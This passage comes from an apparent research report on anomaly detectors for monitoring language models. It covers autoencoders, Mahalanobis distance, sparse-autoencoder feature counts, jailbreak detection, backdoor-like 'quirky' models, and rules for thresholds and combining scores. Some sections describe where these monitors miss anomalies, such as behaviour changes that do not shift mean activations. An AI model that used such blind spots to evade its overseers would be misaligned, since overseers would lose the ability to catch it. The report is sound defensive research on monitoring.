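M is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the encoded training examples, and ℓ is the reconstruction loss. Dividing each by its standard deviation on normal validation examples keeps either from dominating. Combining M and ℓ is much like combining T² with PCA's reconstruction error, but on a curved surface.

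The table compares the two scores for each normal digit, using the bottleneck width that worked best for reconstruction error alone.

| Normal digit | AUROC, reconstruction error | AUROC, with latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 6 | 0.945 | 0.956 |
| 7 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
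| 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| 9 | 0.916 | 0.946 |

The combined score did better on eight of the ten digits but much worse on 5, so the average rose only from about 0.92 to 0.93. A better reason to use the method is that it makes the choice of width matter less. With 2 as the normal digit and a width of 64, reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.696 and the combined score had 0.937. At the widest setting, however, the combined score was worse for both 0 and 2.

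Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances or densities in the latent space always work. Their blend of 0 and 1 came from the border between the two digits' latent regions, so a distance from a single mean fitted to both digits could easily make it look normal. Denouden and colleagues avoided this by training each network on one digit, and left mixtures to future work. Most language-model monitors have a mixed trusted set, so a latent distance may need a separate mean for each cluster.

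### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) tries to organise the latent space during training. For each latent coordinate j, the encoder outputs a mean mⱼ and a standard deviation sⱼ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian they define. The training loss has an extra term:

loss = reconstruction error + β · ½ Σ (mⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − log sⱼ²).

The extra term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero only if every input gets the standard Gaussian, and then the bottleneck carries no information. Reducing the divergence therefore tends to increase the reconstruction error, and β sets the balance between the two. The anomaly score can be the reconstruction error alone or the whole loss, which also rises with distance from the centre of the latent space because it includes mⱼ².

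VAEs have often been worse detectors than ordinary autoencoders. In Yong and Brintrup's test with photographs and house numbers, a VAE with a bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.398, compared with 0.686 for an ordinary autoencoder with a bottleneck. The difference almost disappeared when both had skip connections.

Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp, high-quality images and tested it on degraded ones. It did worse than chance at detecting blur, with an average AUROC of 0.133. The extra loss term had made it discard fine detail, which blurred images lack anyway, so its mean squared error under the strongest blur was nearly nine times lower than on the sharp originals. On rain, it did much better than the ordinary autoencoder, with an AUROC of 0.791 compared with 0.440.

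### Training the network to reject changes

Another remedy is to give the network something to reject. Yamaç and colleagues take a normal example x, add a disturbance to get x̃, and feed x̃ to the autoencoder. If x̂ is the output and d measures distance, they add this to the usual loss:

d(x̂, x) + max(0, α d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃)).

The first part rewards the network for recovering the clean example. The second penalises output that stays too close to the disturbed example, with a margin that grows with the size of the disturbance. Training requires no labelled anomalies.

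On degraded images, this raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. Some of the tests were easier because the training disturbances included blur, noise and compression. Training did not include rain or underwater effects, and the AUROC rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater effects. On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the AUROC rose only from 0.893 to 0.897, but adding a second autoencoder inside the latent space and a sparsity penalty raised it to 0.928.

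The method's theoretical guarantee covers only the disturbances used in training. These are fairly easy to choose for photographs but much harder to choose for activations, because it is less clear which changes to an activation resemble a jailbreak or a backdoor.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder expands the activation instead of compressing it, for example from 4,096 coordinates to 65,536 features, with only a few dozen active at once. The builder can enforce this limit by keeping only the k largest features and setting the rest to zero, or by penalising total activity in the training loss. The limit serves the same purpose as the bottleneck. Researchers usually train these networks to find interpretable features, so a builder may already have one for the monitored model.

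One score is again the reconstruction error, which should be high if the activation contains something that no feature represents. Another score, which Johnston and colleagues tried on their "quirky" models, is the number of active features that were never active on the trusted set.

The right score depends on the training data. If the builder trains the sparse autoencoder only on trusted activations, training does not reward learning a feature for the anomaly, so the anomaly can show up only as a high reconstruction error or an odd combination of familiar features. Training on a broad collection of activations may produce a feature for the anomaly. The reconstruction error can then be low, and counting new features is the better test. Johnston and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the base models, before fine-tuning made the models quirky, so the autoencoders may have lacked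 features specific to the new behaviour.

Counting new features also requires a large trusted set. Suppose 20,000 features each fire on one normal example in 10,000. A normal input then activates two of them on average. With 2,000 trusted examples, each feature has an 82% chance of never having appeared, so a normal input has about 1.6 "new" features on average. With 50,000 trusted examples, the average falls to about 0.01.

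### Two detectors on neural representations

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, by Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), shows what can happen when the reconstructor is too good. Their robot points a camera at industrial gauges, and the detector has to distinguish successful readings, known failures, and unfamiliar conditions such as glare and blur. They used Nvidia's pretrained video autoencoder, Cosmos, without changing its weights. They placed a world model, a network that predicts the next frame's latent vector from the current one, between the encoder and decoder. They trained one world model on successes and another on known failures, and counted a video as unfamiliar only if its score exceeded both models' thresholds.

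The table shows the results with thresholds at the 90th percentile of calibration scores.

| Score | Unfamiliar videos identified | Successes identified |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 49% | 40% |
| Error in predicting the next latent vector | 91% | 91% |
| Mahalanobis distance in the latent space | 100% | 90% |

Ho and colleagues explain that Cosmos was built for reconstruction and so "left little anomaly signal", even in videos of failures. Predicting the next latent vector was harder, and the models did it well only for the kind of video they had been trained on. The perfect result for Mahalanobis distance is less reliable than it looks, because the test had only 53 unfamiliar videos and the distance tended to overfit the calibration set. Shrinkage and PCA made the distance more stable but less able to distinguish normal from unfamiliar videos.

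They also report that reconstruction error worked better when they compressed the images more before encoding, but their figures are mixed. The share of unfamiliar videos that exceeded the success model's threshold rose from 53% to 60%, while the share that exceeded both thresholds fell from 49% to 45%. Even with compressed inputs, the autoencoder still has to be trained on the trusted set alone.

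Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *JailDAM* to detect jailbreaks of models that process both images and text. It doesn't use the monitored model's activations, so it also works on models whose internals are hidden. GPT-4o turns written content policies into a list of unsafe concepts, 40 for each category of harm. CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors, then measures how closely an input matches each concept. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the pattern of matches for safe inputs, and a high reconstruction error suggests a jailbreak.

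JailDAM's overall AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the next best method. Part of this performance comes from updating the concept list during use, replacing rarely used concepts with whatever the existing ones fail to explain in new inputs. Without updates, the AUROC was 0.904, 0.838 and 0.853 on the three jailbreak collections. With updates, it was 0.947 on the first. For the third, the paper gives 0.947 in one place and 0.873 in another, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

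JailDAM's autoencoder never trains on harmful examples, but the concept list gives it a good deal of information about harm that a detector fitted to raw activations wouldn't have. All the harmless test inputs came from one collection, MM-Vet, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that collection. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found that detectors fitted only to normal data tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for attacks. Testing JailDAM on harmless inputs from several other collections would show how often it makes the same mistake.

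## What each detector catches and misses

Suppose that trusted activations have three coordinates. The first, x₁, takes every value between −1 and 1 equally often. The second is x₂ = x₁², and the third, x₃, is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The normal points then form a thin curved ribbon with its mean at (0, 1/3, 0). The coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1/3, 4/45 and 0.0001, so

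M² = 3x₁² + 11.25(x₂ − 1/3)² + 10,000x₃².

PCA with k = 1 keeps only the x₁ direction, so its reconstruction error is (x₂ − 1/3)² + x₃². An ideal autoencoder would learn the whole curve x₂ = x₁² and replace every input with the nearest point on it, so its score would be the squared distance to the curve.

The table lists the scores of four anomalies. The last row gives the normal range of each score, which is also the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

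| Point | M² | PCA error, k = 1 | Ideal autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/3, 0) | 0, missed | 0, missed | 0.11, caught |
| (3, 9, 0) | 872, caught | 75, caught | 0, missed |
| (5, 1/3, 0) | 75, caught | 0, missed | 15.5, caught |
| (0, 0, 0.1) | 101, caught | 0.12, missed | 0.01, caught |
| 99% of normal points | below 10 | below 0.42 | below 0.0007 |

The first point is the mean. It lies inside the bend of the curve, where there are no normal points, but its M² score is lower than any normal point's.

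The second point follows the curve far beyond the trusted data, so the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. The third lies on the line that PCA keeps. Its T² is 75, so computing T² alongside the reconstruction error would catch it.

The fourth point is ten standard deviations from normal along x₃, but that adds only 0.01 to its PCA error, while the normal point (0, 0, 0) has an error of 0.11. The ideal autoencoder catches the fourth point because its errors on normal points are tiny. A real autoencoder never fits perfectly, and one whose error on normal points is usually above 0.01 would miss it.

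These results depend on how the builder fits each detector. With k = 2, the PCA error is x₃², so PCA catches (0, 0, 0.1) and misses the other three, including the only one it caught before. PCA catches nothing in this example that M² misses, partly because there are only three coordinates. With thousands of coordinates, dilution can make M² miss a shift that the PCA error detects, as in the earlier example with 4,096.

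Real autoencoders also extend the curve differently. The ReLU networks that Bouman and Heskes trained on this curve continued it in straight lines beyond the data. A network that continues along the curve's slope at (1, 1) would reconstruct (3, 5, 0) perfectly but give (3, 9, 0) an error of about 3.2. It would still miss anomalies, but in a different place. A Mahalanobis detector would catch the one at (3, 5, 0), where M² is 272.

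### Whether real activations look like this

The autoencoder's advantage at (0, 1/3, 0) comes from the curve, so its advantage on real activations depends on how curved they are. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) tests how curved they are using the tangent space, the directions in which an activation can move slightly and still look like a real one. If a model stores a concept as a straight direction, making the concept stronger or weaker gives another realistic activation, so that direction lies in the tangent space. If the model stores a concept as a position on a circle around the origin, the activation points at right angles to the tangent. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the straight parts and remove much of the curved ones.

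The first test of the method used a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to rebuild a list of eight numbers. The network used circles for the addition and straight directions for the rebuilding. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the rebuilding almost perfectly and reduced the addition to chance, while keeping only the rest did the reverse.

In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Mackey and colleagues found that most of the content they could interpret was in the tangent part, except on tasks with known curved geometry. Earlier research had found, for example, that language models represent the days of the week as a circle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) puts more weight on curvature, finding that straight directions are often an inadequate description of how models represent their predictions, but its experiments cover only numerical tasks.

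Even if every concept is a straight direction, normal activations form many flat pieces that meet at edges, rather than filling a single flat subspace, because each activation contains only a few of the many available concepts. A single Gaussian or PCA subspace also covers the empty space between the pieces, so it can miss an anomaly there just as it misses (0, 1/3, 0). Fitting several clusters may help as much as an autoencoder here, and it is easier.

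Chen and colleagues found evidence of such pieces. They encoded safe activations from Llama 3 8B with a sparse autoencoder and divided them into clusters. Explaining 90% of the variance took 72 principal components across all the features, but a median of 22 within a cluster. The drop is partly because they counted only each cluster's most frequently active features. On Qwen3 8B, the number of components fell from 43 to 20.

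There is also evidence of anomalies like (0, 0, 0.1), in directions where normal activations hardly vary. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that the most telling signs of misbehaviour are in the coordinates with the least normal variation, so it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* tested this more directly on the "quirky" models. Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.796 using only the top principal components and 0.871 using all directions. The low-variance directions therefore helped, but most of the signal remained without them.

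On some tasks, the anomaly is easy to see in the top principal components. In EleutherAI's plots of layer 16 for the city-population questions, the first component clearly separates normal from anomalous examples, and the second separates the easy trusted questions from the harder normal ones. A detector that measures distance along both components would respond to harmless differences in difficulty as well as to the anomaly.

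### Detectors on the "quirky" models

The broadest comparison of scoring methods on language models uses the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. Johnston and colleagues scored activations and the attributions described earlier, which estimate how much each attention head affects the model's answer. They also scored probe-shift features, which measure each head's effect on a probe that predicts the answer. A normalising flow is a reversible network that transforms activations so that they follow a simple distribution. The table gives the average AUROC for detectors fitted without any test data.

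| What the detector measures | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
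| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of new features | not tested | 0.737 |

(Scores that used batches of unlabelled test examples did better, especially one called quantum entropy.)

Local outlier factor did better than Mahalanobis distance in every pairing, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 on activations. The elaborate features also helped little. EleutherAI found that Mahalanobis distance surprisingly gave nearly the same result on each Llama task with raw activations as with the output of the normalising flow, even though the flow should change the distribution considerably. Two methods that don't look for outliers did worse. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions averaged 0.642 on Mistral, and checking whether a reworded prompt changed the answer averaged 0.506.

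The Llama averages are hard to interpret because they include three tasks on which Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently. Without those tasks, Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations has an average AUROC of 0.857 instead of 0.741. Its AUROC was between 0.964 and 1.000 on the five arithmetic tasks. Llama also treated the two groups differently on sentiment and city populations, but Mahalanobis distance barely detected this, with AUROCs of 0.541 and 0.491.

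The best explanation so far is the distance between the two groups of activations. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr Σ,

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt, and tr Σ is the total variance of all the test activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science questions, where the balance of true and false answers had also changed. Llama had a lower S than Mistral, which fits its lower AUROCs. A builder can't compute S without examples of the anomaly, but the result suggests that these detectors mostly catch anomalies that shift the average activation. EleutherAI found these results discouraging, since a model could behave differently in ways that matter without a shift large enough to detect. It has since made this line of research a lower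 priority.

Detectors caught some anomalies with attribution features that they missed with activations. On the sentence task mentioned earlier, the local outlier factor on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. But on sentiment, activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.658 compared to 0.432 for attribution. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

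Since the two kinds of feature work on different tasks, combining them ought to help, but as mentioned earlier, it didn't. EleutherAI tried two simple ways on Mistral, using Mahalanobis distance:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations alone | 0.871 |
| Attribution alone | 0.805 |
| Both joined into one vector before scoring | 0.850 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.843 |

(These figures come from an earlier round of experiments, so the first differs from the 0.816 above.) The joined vector did better than activations alone only on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give different answers, and the difference was slight (0.869 compared with 0.856). Averaging gives the worse score as much weight as the better one on every task, which may explain why it didn't help.

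EleutherAI also tried Mahalanobis distance on images altered to fool a classifier. The detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, on a standard classifier, but was no better than chance on a classifier designed to resist such attacks. On the second classifier, attribution features did slightly better than chance.

### Similar AUROCs can hide different catches

On the quirky models, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse-autoencoder features, but only 0.60 with those of a detector using attribution features. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations "end up drawing the same distinctions".

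The correlations don't show that two detectors catch the same examples within a task. Each data point is a pair of AUROCs for one task at one layer, so a high correlation means only that both detectors do well on the same tasks. Correlations also tend to be high when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. On Llama, any two detectors that are nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance elsewhere will have highly correlated AUROCs. The 0.99 correlation is also based on fewer data points than the others, because sparse autoencoders were available for only two layers.

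The correlations also cover only one of this report's three detectors, because Johnston and colleagues didn't test PCA reconstruction error or an ordinary autoencoder. SafetyNet's results, described earlier, include all three and show large differences, but they are more useful for choosing a detector than for judging whether a second one would help.

To find out whether two detectors catch the same anomalies, a builder has to compare them example by example:

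1. Set both thresholds on the same calibration set, at the same false positive rate.
2. Run both detectors on a set of known anomalies that played no part in fitting or tuning them.
3. Count the anomalies that both catch, that only one catches, and that neither catches.
4. Find the share of detector A's misses that detector B catches, and compare it with B's recall on all the anomalies.
5. Count the overlap in false alarms on normal examples in the same way.

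Suppose detector A catches 60 of 100 anomalies and detector B catches 50. These recalls are the same in every row below, but the benefit of adding B varies widely.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B nearly duplicates A | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| The two are independent | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| B fills A's gaps | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% |

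The last column is based on only 40 misses, so an observed 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A useful test therefore needs several hundred anomalies.

The builder should also count separately for each kind of anomaly. If A catches most backdoors and B catches most jailbreaks, pooling the two kinds makes the detectors look complementary, even if neither adds anything to the other on either kind. Running the test on two copies of the same detector, fitted on different halves of the trusted set, also helps. The copies will disagree on some examples by chance, and a different kind of detector should add more catches than a second copy does. Step 5 matters because B's extra catches may come with extra false alarms, and lowering A's threshold might have caught as many anomalies with the same number of false alarms.

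### Seven detectors on harmful content

In the largest comparison on ordinary harmful content, Chen and colleagues tested seven detectors fitted only on safe examples. These included Mahalanobis distance; a Gaussian mixture, which fits several clusters, each with its own diagonal covariance; and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the safe activations.

Chen and colleagues also introduced two detectors that group the safe examples into clusters using sparse-autoencoder features. FreqMask-KM keeps only the features that are most often active on safe examples and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre. LearnedMask-LoRA learns which features to keep for each cluster and scores an activation by its reconstruction error using only those features. On some models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster.

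Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by recall at a 5% false positive rate.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian mixture | One-class SVM | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892, 46% | 0.881, 66% | 0.829, 69% | 0.914, 68% | 0.896, 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913, 41% | 0.906, 38% | 0.841, 19% | 0.937, 46% | 0.912, 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914, 46% | 0.942, 64% | 0.885, 25% | 0.915, 43% | 0.917, 58% |
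| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843, 42% | 0.925, 73% | 0.850, 57% | 0.900, 54% | 0.919, 72% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901, 64% | 0.861, 62% | 0.886, 51% | 0.856, 26% | 0.904, 64% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756, 26% | 0.780, 34% | 0.756, 22% | 0.762, 29% | 0.794, 36% |

No detector is best on every model, and AUROC is again a poor guide to recall. On Ministral, the one-class SVM has the lowest AUROC in the table but the highest recall. Across the five larger models, Mahalanobis distance, the mixture and Chen and colleagues' two detectors have similar average AUROCs, between 0.893 and 0.909, but their average recalls range from 47% to 62%.

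At this false positive rate, the Gaussian mixture looks like a better choice than the single Gaussian used by Mahalanobis distance. Its recall was 8 to 30 percentage points higher on four of the six models and less than 3 points lower on the other two. It achieved this despite ignoring correlations within each cluster, which fits the view that activations form many separate clusters.

The remaining two detectors, Deep SVDD and CVDD, did badly. Deep SVDD trains a network to map safe activations close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the score. Its AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.665 and varied a lot between training runs. CVDD, a version with several points, ranged from 0.545 to 0.712. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that compressing all activations in the same way, as a standard autoencoder does, works poorly on language models, but neither method scores reconstruction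 error, and the study includes no ordinary autoencoder or PCA detector. LearnedMask-LoRA, which does score reconstruction error, was among the best detectors, so reconstruction error can be a useful score when each cluster has its own limited set of features.

It is less clear which part of the new detectors explains their results. Using sparse-autoencoder features instead of activations raised CVDD's average AUROC on the larger models from 0.692 to 0.806. Restricting FreqMask-KM to the common features raised its AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Choosing the common features separately for each cluster, which seems closer to Chen and colleagues' theory, lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790.

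Their tests also suggest that a detector that only counts new features would miss some adversarial inputs that a distance-based detector could catch. On Ministral, Llama and Gemma, grouping the safe examples only by which features were active worked worse than also using how strongly they were active. Chen and colleagues attribute this to adversarial inputs that activate mostly the same features as safe ones, but at different strengths.

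All these results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. They also searched a wider range of settings for FreqMask-KM on GPT-oss and Gemma, so small differences between it and the older methods mean little. They report only averages, so the published results don't show whether the mixture and LearnedMask-LoRA, which had similar recall on most models, caught the same harmful responses.

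## Setting thresholds and combining scores

A monitor that runs several detectors needs a rule for combining their scores into one alarm. The builder needs to know how high each detector scores normal inputs, both to design any such rule and to set a threshold for a single detector.

### Quantiles and mean plus kσ

The safest threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 991st smallest score. A new normal example then has a 1% chance of scoring higher, whatever the shape of the score distribution, as long as the example comes from the same source as the calibration examples.

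That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. The rate for one particular set can be higher or lower, and small sets leave a lot to chance:

| Calibration examples | Actual false positive rate, 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2% to 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Feng and colleagues set their thresholds at a quantile of the scores of 2,160 safe conversations and measured the 1% false positive rate on the same conversations. The rate on new conversations of the same kind could easily be from 0.7% to 1.4%.

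The other common threshold is μ + kσ, where μ and σ are here the mean and standard deviation of the calibration scores. If the scores are Gaussian, k = 2 flags 2.3% of normal inputs and k = 3 flags 0.13%. *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (Kriegel et al., 2011) describes three standard deviations as a common rule of thumb for Gaussian distributions. But anomaly scores are often skewed. A distance or a squared error can't fall below zero and has no upper limit, so some normal examples usually form a long tail of high scores. The table shows the effect of using the same k with two skewed distributions, an exponential and a log-normal in which the logarithm of the score has a standard deviation of 1.

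| Threshold | Gaussian scores flagged | Exponential scores flagged | Log-normal scores flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ + 0.5σ | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| μ + 2σ | 2.3% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| μ + 3σ | 0.13% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

At k = 3, the skewed scores produce about 14 times as many false alarms as the builder expects. At k = 0.5 they produce fewer than expected, so no single correction works for every k.

Kriegel and colleagues also warn that the mean and standard deviation are sensitive to outliers. Suppose 1,000 calibration scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding one corrupted example with a score of 100 raises the threshold at μ + 2σ from 2 to 6.7, while a quantile threshold moves by at most one place in the sorted list.

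With n calibration examples, the lowest false positive rate a quantile threshold can target is 1/(n + 1), so 200 examples can't support a target of 0.1%. The formula μ + kσ still gives a threshold in that case, but it is a guess about a part of the tail where the builder has no data.

### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores from different detectors are rarely comparable. Feng and colleagues note that their Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100, while their guard models output much smaller numbers. The gap can be more extreme. The local outlier factor is about 1 for a typical normal point, while scores from ABOD, an angle-based method, can exceed 80,000, and low ABOD scores indicate anomalies. Kriegel and colleagues, who give these examples, recommend rescaling each detector's scores without reversing the ranking of any two inputs. This hardly affects how well each detector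 works alone, but it can completely change how well the detectors work together.

A z-score is the raw score minus the calibration mean, divided by the calibration standard deviation. Suppose the squared Mahalanobis distance has a calibration mean of 4,300 and a standard deviation of 150, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If a new activation scores 4,750 on the first and 1.7 on the second, both z-scores are 3, but averaging the raw scores would in effect ignore the autoencoder.

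Equal z-scores needn't be equally unusual, though. A p-value measures how unusual a score is directly, by counting:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

A Mahalanobis score of 4,750 has a p-value of 0.002 if one of 1,000 calibration examples scores at least that high. If the autoencoder's reconstruction errors are skewed and 18 of the examples have errors of at least 1.7, an error of 1.7 has a p-value of 0.019, nearly ten times as high. A rule that raises an alarm whenever either z-score exceeds 3 would get most of its false alarms from the autoencoder.

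A score's rank among the calibration scores carries the same information as a p-value. Some evaluations instead rank each input within the test batch. A deployed monitor can't do this, because an input's score would then depend on what other users sent.

Every score above the highest calibration score gets the same p-value, whether it is slightly higher or a thousand times higher. Z-scores preserve that difference, so they may be preferable when the calibration set is small, perhaps computed on the logarithms of the scores to reduce skew.

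### Six ways to combine them

| Rule | How it works | Labelled anomalies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any-vote | Raise an alarm if any score exceeds its own threshold | No |
| Maximum | Use the highest z-score | No |
| Average | Use the mean z-score | No |
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add | Depends on how the builder chooses the weights |
| Fisher's method | Use −2 Σ ln pᵢ | No |
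| Logistic regression | Learn the weights that best separate normal from anomalous examples | Yes |

Any-vote and the maximum are nearly the same rule. If every detector has the same false positive rate, any-vote raises an alarm when the smallest p-value is below a cutoff. Thresholding the maximum score does the same if the detectors' scores on normal inputs have distributions of the same shape.

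### What any-vote costs

Every detector in an any-vote adds its own false alarms. If each of m independent detectors has a false positive rate of p, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. For four detectors with Gaussian scores:

| Threshold | One detector | Any-vote of four |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 0.5σ | 31% | 77% |
| μ + 2σ | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| μ + 2.81σ | 0.25% | 1% |

(SafetyNet, the four-detector ensemble of Chaudhary and Barez, uses k = 2 on one benchmark and k = 0.5 on the other.)

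To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%, each detector must have a rate of about 0.25%, which raises its threshold from 2.33 to 2.81 standard deviations. Setting a quantile threshold that high also requires about 400 calibration examples.

The higher thresholds reduce recall for any anomaly that only one detector responds to. The next table gives recall at a combined false positive rate of 1%, again for independent Gaussian scores. The single-detector column assumes the builder picked a detector that responds to the anomaly.

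| What the anomaly does to the four scores | Single detector | Any-vote | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one by 3 standard deviations | 75% | 58% | 20% |
| Raises all four by 1.5 standard deviations | 20% | 33% | 75% |
| Raises all four by 3 standard deviations | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Any-vote loses 17 percentage points in the first row because three detectors use up part of the false-alarm budget and contribute almost nothing. The average loses far more because three ordinary scores dilute the unusual one. When the anomaly affects every score a little, the average is much better than any-vote. Any-vote is therefore a better starting point for a builder who expects each detector to catch different anomalies, and the average for one who expects weak signs in several detectors at once.

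### Fisher's method

Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, adds up evidence in the same spirit as the average but works on p-values. For m independent detectors, −2 Σ ln pᵢ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom on normal inputs, and this gives a combined p-value. With two detectors, the combined p-value has a simple form:

p = q(1 − ln q), where q = p₁p₂.

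Suppose we allow a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Fisher's method raises an alarm when the combined p-value is below 0.01, and any-vote raises one when either detector's p-value is below about 0.005.

| P-values of the two detectors | Any-vote | Fisher's combined p-value | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 and 0.04 | missed | 0.0093 | caught |
| 0.002 and 0.9 | caught | 0.013 | missed |

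In the first case, neither score is unusual alone, but the two rarely occur together. In the second, one detector gives a very unusual score, but the other's ordinary score partly offsets it.

Both calculations assume that the detectors are independent on normal inputs. In practice their scores are often correlated, because an odd but harmless prompt tends to get high anomaly scores from several detectors at once. In the extreme case of two identical detectors, any-vote has a false positive rate of 0.5% instead of the intended 1%. Fisher's method counts the same evidence twice, which raises its false positive rate to 3.6%.

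Any-vote's false positive rate is at most the sum of the detectors' individual rates, however the detectors are related, but Fisher's method has no such bound.

A builder can avoid the problem by computing the combined score for each calibration example and setting the threshold at the quantile of those scores that gives the target rate. This works for any of the rules and automatically accounts for the correlation. It is best to use different normal examples for the scaling and for the threshold.

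Calibration sets the false positive rate but does not balance the detectors' influence on the combined score. Averaging the scores from three versions of Mahalanobis distance and one autoencoder, for example, gives the autoencoder only a quarter of the weight. *Model Combination*, part of the documentation for the Python library PyOD, describes a rule called maximum of average, which averages the scores within subgroups and then takes the highest average. Putting the three Mahalanobis scores in one subgroup would stop them from outweighing the autoencoder.

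### Why averages and maxima behave differently

*Variance Reduction in Outlier Ensembles*, a chapter by Aggarwal and Sathe, divides a detector's error into squared bias and variance. Variance comes from chance differences between fits, such as which trusted examples the builder collected or which random weights an autoencoder started from. Bias is the error that would remain if the detector's scores were averaged over all such differences. For example, PCA's reconstruction error is biased because it does not change when activations shift inside the subspace.

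Averaging reduces variance. If m detectors each have variance v and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging the scores of five detectors with equal variance reduces the variance to 20% of a single detector's if they are independent, but only to 92% if their pairwise correlation is 0.9. Correlation also limits the benefit of taking the maximum score. Feng and colleagues took the maximum over five guard models and did no better than with a single model, because the five outputs were highly correlated.

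Averaging scores should help most with autoencoders trained from different starting weights. Refitting a Mahalanobis detector on the same trusted set gives the same scores, so averaging them has no effect.

Averaging the detectors' scores keeps any bias they share and dilutes the score of a detector that doesn't share it. Taking the maximum can reduce bias, because one detector is enough to raise the combined score, but it also selects whichever score is highest by chance. On normal inputs, the maximum of four independent Gaussian z-scores averages about 1, compared with 0 for a single score. *Model Combination Methods for Outlier Ensembles* describes the choice of combination rule as crucial to the result.

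Without labelled anomalies, a builder can't measure bias and can only guess whether adding a detector has reduced it. The companion chapter, *Bias Reduction in Outlier Ensembles: The Guessing Game*, discusses this problem.

### Choosing weights

A weighted sum lets a builder trust some scores more than others, but the weights have to come from somewhere. Feng and colleagues add an anomaly score to the output of a guard model:

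combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score.

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, at a 1% false positive rate. At λ = 0, the combined score is just the guard score. As λ grows, ordinary variation in the anomaly score spreads out the scores of safe conversations. The threshold has to rise, and eventually some unsafe conversations that the guard model used to catch fall below it. The rule stops just before that point, which gives the anomaly detector as much influence as possible without harming what already works. (When they use two anomaly detectors, they first average the normalised scores.)

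The rule needs labelled examples of familiar harms but none of the unfamiliar failures the anomaly detector is meant to catch, so the test on those failures stays fair. The rule suits an operator who already has a guard model. Someone with only normal data can't use it, but equal weights on z-scores are a reasonable substitute.

The choice of λ is also noisy. Feng and colleagues had 784 familiar unsafe conversations, and the guard model caught about 91% of them. The sampling error on that figure is about one percentage point, so another sample of the same size could have led to a different λ.

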